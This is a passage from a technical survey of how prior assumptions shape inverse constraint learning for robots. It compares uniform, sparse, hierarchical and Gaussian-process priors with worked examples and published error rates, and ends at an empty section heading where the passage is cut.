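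Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue in *Estimation under Ambiguity* that both extremes often describe a researcher's knowledge poorly, and propose a limited set of priors instead. In the room, an observer might allow any probability from 0.5 to 0.8 that F is forbidden if A is forbidden, and any from 0.02 to 0.05 if A is permitted. After ten walks, the overall probability that F is forbidden lies between 0.48 and 0.77. This range is wide, but it is enough to advise against entering F unless the detour is very long.

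Limited sets of priors have their own problem, which *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) analyses. It arises when someone updates every prior in the set and then acts on the worst case. Suppose that the observer fixes F's overall prior at exactly 0.1 and allows every possible dependence on A. This is a natural choice because it is often easier to put a number on each cell than on how the cells are related. A robot that may enter F if the worst-case probability that F is forbidden is at most 0.105 can enter. Suppose the robot then learns for certain whether A is forbidden. If A is forbidden, the worst-case probability for F is 1. If A is permitted, it is 0.111. The robot will therefore refuse to enter F whatever it learns about A, although it was willing to enter before.

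No single prior in the set supports both worst cases, because the first requires F to be forbidden whenever A is, and the second requires F to be free whenever A is forbidden. Lim proves that updating preserves the original set of beliefs only if the set lets beliefs vary separately within each identified set, and argues that people should decide on the updated worst case only under that condition. The ranges of 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.02 to 0.05 meet it, as does the full ambiguity of Giacomini and Kitagawa. Fixing F's overall prior at 0.1 does not, because a higher probability in one case then forces a lower one in the other. For sets that fail the condition, the alternative is to choose an action for each possible result before seeing the data. Lim treats this as the benchmark, though it is usually harder to compute.

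Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the estimated identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside the Bayesian result. This seems the better policy for constraint learning, because readers can't always tell from a posterior alone how much of it came from the demonstrations and how much from the prior. After ten walks, an observer who gave A a prior of 0.01 puts it at 0.70, while an observer with the 0.7 link puts F at 0.67. These posteriors are nearly equal, but ten more walks past A would raise the first above 0.99 and the second only to 0.70.

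A report of this kind can still understate the prior's role if it assumes that the prior no longer matters for identified cells. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for the identified part because its influence vanishes in large samples, but ten walks are a small sample. E is identified, yet observers who start with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5 for it have the same probabilities, to two decimal places, after the ten walks. Until someone has recorded thousands of walks, an accurate report would have to give a range for E as well as for F.

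## Independent and sparse priors over single states

If the cells are independent under the prior, F keeps its prior probability of being forbidden. The same probability applies to every other state without evidence. Researchers have chosen this probability in quite different ways, and some methods imply a value that their designers never stated.

### Every set equally probable

Someone who knows nothing about a room might give every constraint set the same probability. A room with n cells has 2^n such sets, and each cell belongs to half of them, so each cell has a prior probability of 1/2 of being forbidden. The cells are also independent, because each cell still belongs to half of the remaining sets after we learn whether another cell is forbidden.

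This prior implies a strong belief about the total number of forbidden cells, even though it looks neutral. In a nine-by-nine grid, that number has the same distribution as the number of heads in 81 coin tosses, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 32 and 49. The probability that eight or fewer cells are forbidden, as in a room with one or two small obstacles, is less than one in ten trillion. A path through ten cells for which there is no evidence has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being clear, so a robot that acted on this prior would rarely leave the demonstrated routes.

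With this prior, the ten walks raise the probability for A from 0.5 to 0.996. D rises only to 0.53 and E to 0.5006, while F stays at 0.5. The most probable set still contains D and E as well as A, because any Bayes factor above 1 raises a prior of 0.5 above 0.5. The set is equally probable with or without F.

### BICRL

Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), by Papadimitriou and colleagues, is the best-known Bayesian method in the field and starts from an uninformative prior. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each candidate consists of a zero or a one for every state, indicating whether it is forbidden, and a penalty for entering a forbidden state. For each candidate, BICRL calculates how probable the demonstrations would be if they came from a noisy expert acting under that penalty.

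There are too many candidate sets to check them all, so BICRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and, in the long run, samples each in proportion to its posterior probability. The share of sampled sets that contain a cell estimates the probability that the cell is forbidden. Sampling sets directly is impractical when states are continuous, and Liu and colleagues call extending BICRL to such problems an open question.

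The penalty makes BICRL less sensitive to a stray demonstration than a model with strict constraints. If one of the ten walkers had gone through A, a strict constraint would reduce A's Bayes factor to zero. If entering a forbidden cell instead costs 5 units of reward, the factor is about 1.5, because the nine other walks outweigh the stray one. This fits the claim by Papadimitriou and colleagues that BICRL can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. They also say that it can use partial trajectories and even unconnected state-action pairs.

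None of this gives the method any information about F. If "uninformative" means that every set is equally probable, a correct sampler includes F in half of its samples, however many demonstrations it is given. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods, but for a cell like F, a more accurate posterior is only closer to the prior. The same is true of their hierarchical version, which infers constraints separately in parts of the environment and then combines the results.

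A sampled posterior also makes it hard to tell weak evidence from none. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimate for a cell near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.016, which is just small enough to suggest that D, at 0.53, differs from F. Distinguishing E from F would take well over half a million samples, so they would look the same on a map made from a few thousand.

Liu and colleagues write BICRL's update as a series of runs in which the posterior from one run becomes the prior for the next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if each run uses new demonstrations. Reusing the same demonstrations would count them repeatedly. For example, ten runs on the same ten walks would raise D's factor from 1.14 to about 3.8. Only cells without evidence, such as F, would be unaffected, because their factor would remain 1.

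### A small probability for every state

Most floors are mostly open, and an observer who knows this can replace 1/2 with a smaller number, p0. This gives the simplest sparsity prior, a prior under which few states are forbidden. If the cells are independent, a set with k forbidden cells out of n has this prior probability:

P(C) = p0^k × (1 − p0)^(n − k)

Each additional forbidden cell multiplies the prior probability by p0/(1 − p0), which lowers the log prior by ln((1 − p0)/p0). This reduction is zero when p0 is 0.5, 2.2 when p0 is 0.1 and 4.6 when p0 is 0.01. A penalty on the size of the constraint set is therefore equivalent to a prior if it is subtracted from the log-likelihood.

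Forbidding a cell c that no demonstration visits improves the log-likelihood by −N ln(1 − p_c), where p_c is again the probability that a walker would pass through c if it were permitted. With the rest of the set held fixed, the most probable set includes c only if:

−N ln(1 − p_c) > ln((1 − p0)/p0)

For p0 = 0.01, p_c must exceed 0.37 after 10 walks, 0.045 after 100 and 0.0046 after 1,000. In each case the observer must have expected roughly four or five visits and seen none. State A has a p_c of 0.42, so it exceeds the threshold after 10 walks. State D would need 346 walks with no visit and state E about 19,000. Both numbers are roughly twice those for p0 = 0.1.

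The threshold depends only on the logarithm of p0, so whether p0 is 0.01 or 0.001 matters little for a cell with strong evidence. Ten more walks past A would provide twice the evidence needed to offset this difference. For F, however, the same difference in p0 changes the final probability by a factor of ten.

### The most probable set and the posterior

Since F's evidence is exactly zero, the most probable set leaves F out for any p0 below 1/2. An observer with p0 = 0.49 and another with p0 = 0.001 would both mark every cell without evidence as permitted, even though their posteriors for F would remain 0.49 and 0.001.

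Errors of this kind add up over a large floor. If there are 1,000 cells without evidence and p0 is 0.01, the most probable set contains none of them, yet the observer should expect about ten to be forbidden. The probability that none is forbidden is 0.00004. A single path through 50 of these cells has only a 61 per cent chance of being clear. The most probable set is more probable than any other single set, but there are so many possible sets that it can still be very improbable.

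A program that reports the most probable set of forbidden cells can also call a cell permitted when it is more likely forbidden than not. Suppose A and A2, which lies behind A on the same route, each have a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden. After ten walks, forbidding only A and forbidding only A2 are equally probable explanations, at 0.47 each. Forbidding both is much less probable, because the prior makes a second forbidden cell unlikely and adding it doesn't explain the walks any better. The program must therefore pick one cell and call the other permitted, even though the other has a posterior probability of 0.52 of being forbidden.

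Bayesian methods often report the posterior mean instead, as *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes. For a single cell, the mean is the probability that it is forbidden, so F keeps its p0. But a list of means leaves out how the cells are related. Treating the two values of 0.52 as independent gives a 23 per cent probability that A and A2 are both free, while the posterior gives only 2 per cent. If a program then rounds each mean to "forbidden" or "permitted", F becomes permitted again.

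Whether the rounding matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a shortcut through F saves 10 units of reward and entering a forbidden cell loses 2,000. With p0 = 0.01, the expected loss from entering F is 20, so a robot should take the longer way round, but it would take the shortcut if it treated the most probable set as the truth.

### Adding one constraint at a time

Scobee and Sastry wanted a short list of constraints without having to choose p0. They assumed a uniform prior over the candidate sets of constraints, and had to restrict the candidates because the best-fitting set would otherwise forbid everything the demonstrators had not done. They considered using a library of plausible constraints, but this would give zero probability to everything outside the library. They also considered a penalty on size, which would discourage large sets, but the number of combinations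 to compare grows exponentially with the number of states. They chose to build the set greedily, adding the single constraint that most improves the fit at each step.

A candidate can be one state, one action or one feature (a property that several states may share). The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeats these steps:

1. It calculates how a noisy walker would behave under the constraints found so far.
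2. For each candidate that no demonstration violates, it calculates the proportion of that walker's trajectories that the candidate would rule out. For a state, this is p_c.
3. It takes the candidate with the highest proportion and measures how much adding it would improve the fit to the demonstrations.
4. If the improvement is above a threshold, it adds the candidate and starts again. Otherwise it stops.

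The second step required changing a calculation by Ziebart and colleagues that gives the average number of times a walker enters a cell. In that calculation, a walker who crosses the same cell twice counts twice, but a constraint can rule out each trajectory only once.

Choosing constraints greedily can miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that the first two greedy choices rule out at least 75 per cent as much trajectory probability as the best pair would. The guarantee falls to 70 per cent for three constraints and never goes below 63 per cent. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study an easier sparsity problem in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*. They look for a reward that changes as few times as possible during a task, and their greedy algorithm always finds such a reward.

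The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the observed trajectories with those the model predicts. Scobee and Sastry preferred it to the probability of the whole dataset because that probability depends on how many demonstrations there are, even if each one is equally probable. When the algorithm adds cell c, every demonstrated trajectory becomes more probable by the same ratio, Z(C)/Z(C with c). The KL divergence therefore falls by the logarithm of that ratio:

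Improvement = ln(Z(C) / Z(C with c)) = −ln(1 − p_c)

This is the left side of the inclusion test for the sparse prior, without the factor N. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1, so a cell is included only if its p_c is above about 0.095, however many demonstrations there are. For a Bayesian's most probable set to have the same cut-off, ln((1 − p0)/p0) would have to equal 0.1 × N, which gives p0 = 1/(1 + exp(0.1 × N)).

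| Demonstrations | p_c needed if p0 = 0.01 | p_c needed with a KL threshold of 0.1 | p0 that the KL threshold implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.095 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.17 |
| 46 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.095 | 4 × 10^(−44) |

The algorithm behaves as if more than a quarter of all cells were forbidden when it has ten demonstrations, but as if a forbidden cell were practically impossible when it has 1,000. No single prior can account for both behaviors, because a prior describes beliefs held before seeing any demonstrations and so can't depend on how many there are.

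In the six-cell room, the algorithm adds A, for an improvement of 0.54. It then considers D, finds an improvement of 0.013 and stops. It would still stop there if 1,000 walks had all missed D. But D's Bayes factor would then be about 600,000, and an observer who started with a prior probability of 0.01 that D was forbidden would be almost certain of it. The algorithm's output doesn't distinguish D from F.

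Liu and colleagues write the objective slightly differently in their survey, as the log probability of the excluded trajectories minus α times the number of constraints. This version also omits the number of demonstrations, N, so a fixed α again corresponds to a different prior for each N.

There is still a good reason to use a fixed threshold, which makes more sense as an allowance for errors in the model than as a belief about how common constraints are. A small error in the model of the walker produces a little false evidence per walk, and a Bayesian who trusts the model adds it up. Suppose again that D is permitted and A forbidden, and that the observer assumes β = 0.5 when the walkers have β = 1. An observer with a prior of 0.1 would add D to the most probable set after 28 walks with no visit to D, and there is a 69 per cent chance that 28 walks would all miss it. The observer calculates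 an improvement of 0.08 per walk, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would never add D.

### How the greedy method performed

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. The walker starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in eight directions and tries to reach the bottom-right corner by a short path. Some cells carry one of two features, labelled green and blue. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a forbidden diagonal move, and recording more of the same walks would not have revealed that move if the threshold stayed fixed.

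They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, and measured what share of the selected constraints was false. Lowering the threshold produced more false constraints, while adding demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the recordings very closely, but many of the constraints were false.

The formula for p_c explains this pattern. If a permitted cell has a p_c of exactly 0.095, ten walks will all miss it by chance 37 per cent of the time, and 100 walks will all miss it about once in 22,000 times. A cell that clears the threshold after ten demonstrations could therefore easily have been missed by accident, while one that clears it after 100 is very unlikely to have been, at least if the demonstrations are independent and the model of the walker is right. The growing strictness of the implied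 prior removes the false constraints, but it also excludes real constraints with a low p_c.

The same threshold of 0.1 led to the three false alarms in the experiment with 16 human walkers. With 16 walks, a permitted cell at the threshold goes unvisited 20 per cent of the time, so we should expect a few false alarms on a floor with many cells. People's habits may have added to them. An observer with p0 = 0.01 would have required a p_c of 0.25, which might have avoided the false alarms but could also have missed part of the real obstacle.

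An independent prior gives no reason to fill in the gaps that the algorithm left in the obstacle, though most people would readily do so. Under this prior, the status of a cell's neighbours has no bearing on the cell itself.

McPherson and colleagues ran into a more basic limit when their program placed its sixth constraint on a permitted cell at the border of the demonstrated area. They write that the program had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step, but they say in the caption to their results that it missed those outside this area.

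The border cell ranked above the forbidden cells further out because walkers would have passed through it more often. A smaller p0 would not have changed this order. When every cell has the same prior and the rest of the set is held fixed, cells enter the most probable set in order of p_c, and p0 only determines where the list is cut off. Any cut-off strict enough to exclude the border cell therefore also excludes the real constraints beyond it. An observer could identify those outer constraints without the false one only by using a prior that differs between cells.

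In that experiment, McPherson and colleagues fixed the permitted risk of landing in a forbidden state at 25 per cent per action. Their method can also infer how much risk a demonstrator was prepared to take of entering each state, but the best fit again tends to forbid too much. They prove that lowering the permitted risk never makes the demonstrations less probable, as long as it does not rule any of them out, so they choose the lowest risk consistent with the demonstrations. If the demonstrators never went near a state, they took no risk of entering it, and the algorithm assigns that state the strictest limit that leaves every neighbouring state with at least one permitted action. Inferring a looser limit would require a prior over risk levels.

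### Learning how common constraints are

An observer who doesn't know what p0 should be can treat it as another unknown, θ, the fraction of cells that are forbidden. Given θ, each cell is forbidden independently with probability θ. A simple choice is a uniform prior on θ, which makes every fraction from 0 to 1 equally probable.

Each cell then has a prior probability of 1/2, as it did when every constraint set was equally probable, but the two priors behave very differently. In the 81-cell grid, every total from 0 to 81 forbidden cells now has the same probability, 1 in 82. The cells are also no longer independent, because each one that turns out to be permitted suggests that θ is low. If the observer has settled the status of n cells and k of them are forbidden, the probability for any other cell is:

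P(another cell is forbidden) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. With 2 forbidden cells among 20 settled ones, every other cell, including cells like F, has a probability of 3/22, or about 0.14, of being forbidden. In the six-cell room, the walks show that B and C are permitted and make it nearly certain that A is forbidden, which lowers the probability that F is forbidden from 0.5 to 0.40.

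The cells without evidence remain linked through θ, and this link affects any plan that crosses several of them. If each cell had a fixed probability of 3/22 of being constrained, a path through ten of them would be clear with probability 0.23. When θ is uncertain, the probability rises to 0.30, because θ may be very low, in which case all ten cells are likely to be free.

Counting only the cells whose status is settled can underestimate how common forbidden cells are, because one visit proves that a cell is permitted, while it takes many missed opportunities to make it nearly certain that a cell is forbidden. Suppose there are 20 cells, each of which a walker would cross on 5 per cent of walks if it were permitted, and that 12 have been visited after 20 walks. An observer who counts only the settled cells finds 0 forbidden out of 12 and estimates a probability of 1/14, or 0.07, that a new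 cell is forbidden. But each of the 8 unvisited cells has a Bayes factor of about 2.8 in favour of being forbidden. Including this evidence, and treating the misses as independent, raises the estimate to about 0.16.

A harder problem is that the rule of succession assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping any two cells would not change the observer's prior. This is reasonable for two patches of the same corridor, but it fails when the unvisited terrain is of a different kind, and there is often a reason nobody went there. If the 20 settled cells are in a corridor and the others are in a machine hall behind a locked door, 3/22 is an estimate for the corridor and only weak evidence about the hall. Demonstrators also tend to use routes kept clear, so the fraction of forbidden cells may well be higher elsewhere.

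More demonstrations make this mistake worse. If 200 of 2,000 settled corridor cells are forbidden, the observer would give each hall cell a probability of about 0.10 of being forbidden and be very sure of that fraction, without having learned anything about machinery. An observer who gives the hall its own θ, with its own uniform prior, would keep that probability at 1/2 until someone settles a hall cell. If the two fractions are likely to be similar but not equal, the observer can link them loosely, so that evidence from the corridor has some influence on beliefs about the hall. The strength of that link is also part of the prior, and walks that stay in the corridor cannot test it.

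## Smoothness and Gaussian-process priors

A smoothness prior assumes that nearby states tend to have the same status, so evidence about one state also changes beliefs about its neighbours. This gives the learner a reason to fill gaps in an obstacle, which an independent prior does not.

Constraints on continuous states are usually written as a function g that assigns a number to each state x. A state is forbidden if g(x) is positive and permitted if g(x) is negative, and the boundary lies where g(x) = 0. The learner then needs a prior over functions.

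### Mean, kernel and length-scale

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the values of g at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Two choices determine it completely. The mean function m(x) gives the expected value of g at each point before there are any data, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two points. A common choice is a constant mean m with the squared-exponential kernel:

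k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation of g at any single point and ℓ is the length-scale. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006) describes the length-scale as roughly how far one has to move before the function can change significantly. The correlation between two values of g is 0.61 at a distance of one length-scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three.

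A state is forbidden if g is positive there. Before any data, the probability of this is Phi(m/s), where m and s are the prior mean and standard deviation of g, and Phi is the normal distribution function (the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value). Data change the mean and standard deviation of g at nearby points. Far from all data, the correlations are practically zero, so the mean and standard deviation return to m and s, and the probability returns to the Gaussian-process prior's default, Phi(m/s).

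If m is zero, the default is 1/2, whatever s and ℓ are. Rasmussen and Williams usually set the mean to zero "for notational simplicity", and many applications do the same. This is often harmless when the unknown is a reward. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) puts a zero-mean Gaussian process on the reward, which amounts to expecting an unexplored state to be neither good nor bad. For a constraint, however, zero separates permitted states from forbidden ones, so the same choice makes every unexplored state equally likely to be either.

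In the six-cell room, an observer who wants a default of 0.1 needs m = −1.28 × s. Suppose that F lies one length-scale from A and that the other cells are too far away to matter. The kernel then gives a probability of 0.39 that F is forbidden if A is, whereas the earlier observers had to choose this conditional probability by hand. The ten walks raise the probability that F is forbidden from 0.10 to 0.38. They would raise it only to 0.14 if F were two length-scales from A, and would leave it at 0.10 if F were three away.

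### One contact with a boundary

Demonstrations can reveal more than whether a cell is forbidden. Suppose that states lie along a line and that a demonstration touches the boundary at 0, with the forbidden side to the right. The learner works out that g = 0 at this point and that its slope is 1. Set s and ℓ to 1, and write w for exp(−x²/2), the correlation between the values of g at 0 and at x. Conditioning the Gaussian process on the contact gives:

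Posterior mean at x = m × (1 − w) + x × w

Posterior variance at x = 1 − w² × (1 + x²)

P(x is forbidden) = Phi(posterior mean / posterior standard deviation)

The table gives the results for two prior means.

| Position | P(forbidden), prior mean 0 | P(forbidden), prior mean −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 into the permitted side | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| 2 into the permitted side | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| 1 into the permitted side | 0.12 | 0.03 |
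| 1 into the forbidden side | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 2 into the forbidden side | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 3 into the forbidden side | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Far from the contact | 0.50 | 0.16 |

With a zero prior mean, the learner is fairly confident one length-scale from the contact and almost completely uncertain three length-scales away. At that distance, states on opposite sides of a known boundary get nearly the same probability, 0.51 and 0.49.

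With a mean of −1, the learner expects most of the line to be permitted. It still believes that the forbidden region starts at 0, but it expects the region to be thin, and from about 1.3 length-scales in, it considers each state more likely permitted than forbidden. Both learners have the same data, and a demonstrator who respects the constraint will never go past 0 to show which is right.

Here the learner needs the slope to tell which side of the boundary is forbidden. With a zero prior mean, a contact that revealed only g = 0 would locate the boundary but leave the posterior mean at zero everywhere, so every other state would keep a probability of 1/2.

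In *ErgoSurf*, Schneyer, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of data for a robot that learns the shape of an unknown surface by touch. Each touch gives a point and the direction perpendicular to the surface, and the Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero. They report that its predictions are reliable only within about a length-scale of a touch. Further out, the predictions revert to the prior and can push the robot's estimated surface points away from the real surface. The robot therefore samples new points less than a length-scale away and learns the rest by touch. A constraint learner usually can't do this, because touching the far side of a forbidden region might mean going through it.

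### Finding contacts in demonstrations

A recording of someone's movements does not show where they touched a constraint. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, infer this from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which every locally optimal solution of a constrained problem must satisfy under standard assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also rely on the principle that some constraint must be blocking any small improvement to such a solution. In the KKT conditions, each constraint has a multiplier that measures how strongly it limits improvement, and the multiplier is zero wherever the trajectory does not touch the constraint.

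The learner knows the demonstrator's cost function, the dynamics, and other limits such as the maximum acceleration. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At each time step, it sets the multiplier of the unknown constraint to zero and checks whether the known constraints could explain the trajectory on their own. If they can't, the demonstrator must have been touching the unknown constraint, so g = 0 there.
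2. At each contact, it finds a gradient of g that would explain why the demonstrator did not move further in that direction. (The gradient is the slope in several dimensions, and points into the forbidden side.)
3. It checks whether a gradient in a different direction would explain the trajectory equally well, and discards the contact if so.
4. It fits a Gaussian process to the remaining contacts, using the value 0 and the gradient at each.

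For example, someone who wants a short path would straighten a bend unless something was in the way. But a car may also follow a curve because it can't turn any faster, and the first step is meant to tell these cases apart. In one experiment, it correctly found no contact on a curved path that the car's dynamics explained. Like Chou, Berenson and Ozay's 2018 method, it misses flat stretches of boundary.

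The KKT conditions determine each gradient only up to a positive scale factor. Chou and colleagues accept this because the factor affects how quickly g changes away from the contact, not the direction of the boundary, but it also affects the probabilities nearby. In the one-contact example with a zero prior mean, halving the slope lowers the probability that a state is forbidden from 0.88 to 0.72 at one length-scale into the forbidden side. With a prior mean of −1, the probability falls from 0.66 to 0.43, so the state goes from probably forbidden to probably permitted.

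The data for the fit exclude states that the demonstrator visited without touching the constraint. The learner uses these states only to set the length-scale and the other parameters of the prior, by penalizing settings that make them look unsafe. A normal distribution gives some probability to every value, so even a visited state keeps a small probability of being forbidden. In the maximum-entropy model, by contrast, one visit proves that a state is permitted.

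When planning a new route, Chou and colleagues calculate the probability that all of its states are permitted, taking their correlations into account. With a zero mean, two unexplored states one length-scale apart are both permitted with probability 0.35, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. But the probability that the whole route is permitted can't exceed the probability for any single state on it. A planner that requires a probability of 0.9, as in the experiments, must therefore reject any route containing a state that is permitted with probability 1/2. A route with even one state at the default could be accepted only if m/s were at most −1.28.

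All the plans shown for the car and a quadrotor satisfied the true constraints. However, the stated probability of 0.9 depends on the true constraint being a random draw from the Gaussian process, so it is only as reliable as the prior at points far from the contacts.

### What a margin of safety costs

Chou and colleagues tested the method on five simulated constraints, with between 4 and 50 demonstrations each. An optimisation program generated the demonstrations, so they were locally optimal, unlike most human movements. The method counts a state as safe if the posterior mean of g plus τ posterior standard deviations is at most zero. When τ is 0, the state must be at least as likely to be permitted as forbidden. When τ is 1, the probability that it is permitted must be at least 84 per cent, and when τ is 2.33, at least 99 per cent.

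In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of states falsely classed as safe, and the second is the percentage falsely classed as unsafe. The box-based method comes from an earlier paper, *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020).

| Constraint | No margin | 1 standard deviation | 2 | 2.33 | Box-based method | Neural network |
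|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 1.3 | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 4.7 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| High ground (car) | 1.74 / 0.42 | 0.32 / 58.8 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 0.04 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.12 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes (quadrotor) | 3.23 / 1.65 | 0.46 / 81.1 | 0.19 / 86.6 | 0.14 / 87.2 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree (quadrotor) | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 11.1 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 0 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.16 | 23.4 / 0 |
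| Obstacle (robot arm) | 1.40 / 0.66 | 0.16 / 57.3 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 0.003 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.81 | 15.0 / 0.15 |

Without a margin, the Gaussian process makes few false safe or false unsafe errors. For the car, which must stay below a certain elevation on hilly ground, a margin of one standard deviation cuts the false safe rate from 1.74 to 0.32 per cent but raises the false unsafe rate from 0.42 to 58.8 per cent. Increasing the margin to 2.33 standard deviations raises the false unsafe rate by only another 7.5 percentage points.

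A zero prior mean would explain this jump. Chou and colleagues' posterior formula has no prior mean term, which is equivalent to setting the mean to zero. Far from the contacts, g then has a posterior mean of almost zero and a standard deviation close to s, so a state there is classified as unsafe under any appreciable margin. In the one-contact example, a margin of one standard deviation limits the safe region to within about 1.1 length-scales of the contact.

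It also explains why classification without a margin can work so well far from the data. On the permitted side of the one-contact example, the posterior mean three length-scales away is −0.03, with a standard deviation of almost 1. This is practically no evidence, but the sign is negative, so the state counts as safe. Without a margin, the classification extends the label on each side of the boundary outwards. That works well if the demonstrations have touched every obstacle, but it would also class a second obstacle as safe if no demonstration had come near it.

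The cup gives the best results. Its four demonstrations wipe the inside and the outside, so few states are far from a contact. The tree's results fall between the cup's and the car's. A margin of one standard deviation reduces the tree's false safe rate to about a tenth but produces an 11.1 per cent false unsafe rate. Larger margins raise the false unsafe rate to 37.8 per cent, which is still well below the car's 66.3 per cent.

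The two learned boxes have a different weakness. They are hollow, meaning that the posterior classes some states deep inside them as permitted. Chou and colleagues expected this because no safe demonstration can collect data inside an obstacle. Suppose that demonstrations touch an obstacle from both sides. If it is four length-scales wide, the probability that its midpoint is forbidden is 0.72 with a prior mean of zero and 0.42 with a prior mean of −1. At six length-scales, these fall to 0.53 and 0.18. A negative mean can therefore make wide obstacles hollow. With a zero mean, the midpoint of the wider obstacle is so close to 0.5 that a small error elsewhere in the fit could cause it to be classed as permitted.

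With a margin, the learner classes the inside of the boxes as forbidden because it is uncertain about that region. But under a smoothness prior, it is equally uncertain about the middle of a wide obstacle and open floor that no demonstration approached, since both are far from every contact. No threshold can then class the first as forbidden and the second as permitted. For the boxes, lowering the false safe rate from 3.23 to 0.46 per cent therefore raises the false unsafe rate from 1.65 to 81.1 per cent. To separate the two cases, the learner would need another assumption, such as that a closed surface has a solid interior.

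The learned boxes also show what Chou and colleagues call "ringing effects". The direction of the boundary changes abruptly at the corner of a box, but functions drawn from a squared-exponential Gaussian process are perfectly smooth. A smooth function that has to match two very different gradients close together overshoots, which puts ripples in the boundary. These errors occur close to the data, so they come from a prior that gives sharp corners almost no probability, and not from the lack of contacts that caused the hollow interiors. The box-based method made no errors here, but it was set up in advance to represent the constraint as two boxes.

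Chou and colleagues defend the large areas marked unsafe on the car's map, arguing that such caution "can actually be desirable" because it keeps plans near the data and away from constraints that the demonstrations never touched. They also acknowledge that it may restrict the robot needlessly, and suggest combining the Gaussian process with a partly known shape to reduce the uncertainty. The defence is reasonable for a robot that can stay where people have already been, but the demonstrations provide no evidence that the distant areas are dangerous. The robot avoids them because the prior gives them a probability of 1/2 of being safe and the designer requires a higher probability of safety. If most of the map is open, a prior mean of zero is a bad estimate, and a robot that acts on it will take long detours round empty ground.

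Later work suggests that the default matters much less once there are contacts all round an obstacle. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use the same kind of Gaussian process but request new demonstrations where the boundary is uncertain. On three constraints for a simulated wheeled robot, they classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of 2,500 sampled states correctly, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent when the demonstrations had random starts and goals. Most of the difference was near the edges of the obstacles. These figures depend on the area sampled, because a larger map would contain more states far from every contact.

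### The same uncertainty with the opposite default

How a system treats unexplored states depends on the decision rule as well as the prior. Khan, Ibuki and Chatterjee (2025), in *Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces as Control Barrier Functions for Safe Robot Navigation*, also start from a zero-mean Gaussian process, but they learn obstacles from sensor measurements. Their function has the opposite sign to g, so positive values are safe. They define a state's safety score as its posterior mean plus its posterior variance, and count the state as safe if the score is at least zero.

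Far from the data, the mean is zero and the variance is positive, so this formula classifies every unexplored state as safe. Chou and colleagues' rule, with any margin, classifies the same states as unsafe, although both priors give them a 1/2 probability of being safe. In the one-contact example, the score two length-scales into the forbidden side would be −0.27 + 0.91 = 0.64, which counts as safe. Adding the variance in this way makes the classification more permissive where the robot knows less, although Khan and colleagues call the variance a "safety margin".

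This did not cause collisions in their experiments, in which a simulated arm moved around a model of a rabbit and a real quadrotor flew around a chair. The experiments used sensor data from the surface of each object, plus artificial points just inside and outside it. A robot has some reason to treat the remaining space as free when it can see its obstacles, but much less when it infers them from other people's detours.

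The zero mean also causes trouble in reconstructing the shapes of objects, where the function being learned is often zero on the surface, positive outside and negative inside. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful Euclidean Distance Field from Log-Gaussian Process Implicit Surfaces*, point out that the predicted function falls back to zero far from the measurements, which produces surfaces that don't exist. They solve this by taking the logarithm of the prediction, so the estimated distance to the surface grows without limit as one moves away from the data. This loses the sign, which isn't needed for measuring distances but is needed for constraint learning, because it shows whether a point is inside or outside.

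Another remedy is to build knowledge of the objects into the prior mean. *Near-optimal Active Reconstruction* (2025) describes an object's surface by its distance from a centre and sets the prior mean halfway between the smallest and largest possible distances. The paper notes that this could be a poor choice if all the objects were much larger or smaller than that average. *Building 3D Object Models during Manipulation by Reconstruction-Aware Trajectory Optimization* (2019) tried an elliptical mean to exploit the symmetry of common objects, but found that the results overfitted to the prior and went back to a mean of zero. A specific mean helps where its assumptions hold, but an elliptical mean makes the unmeasured sides of an object look elliptical even when they aren't.

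### Choosing a length-scale

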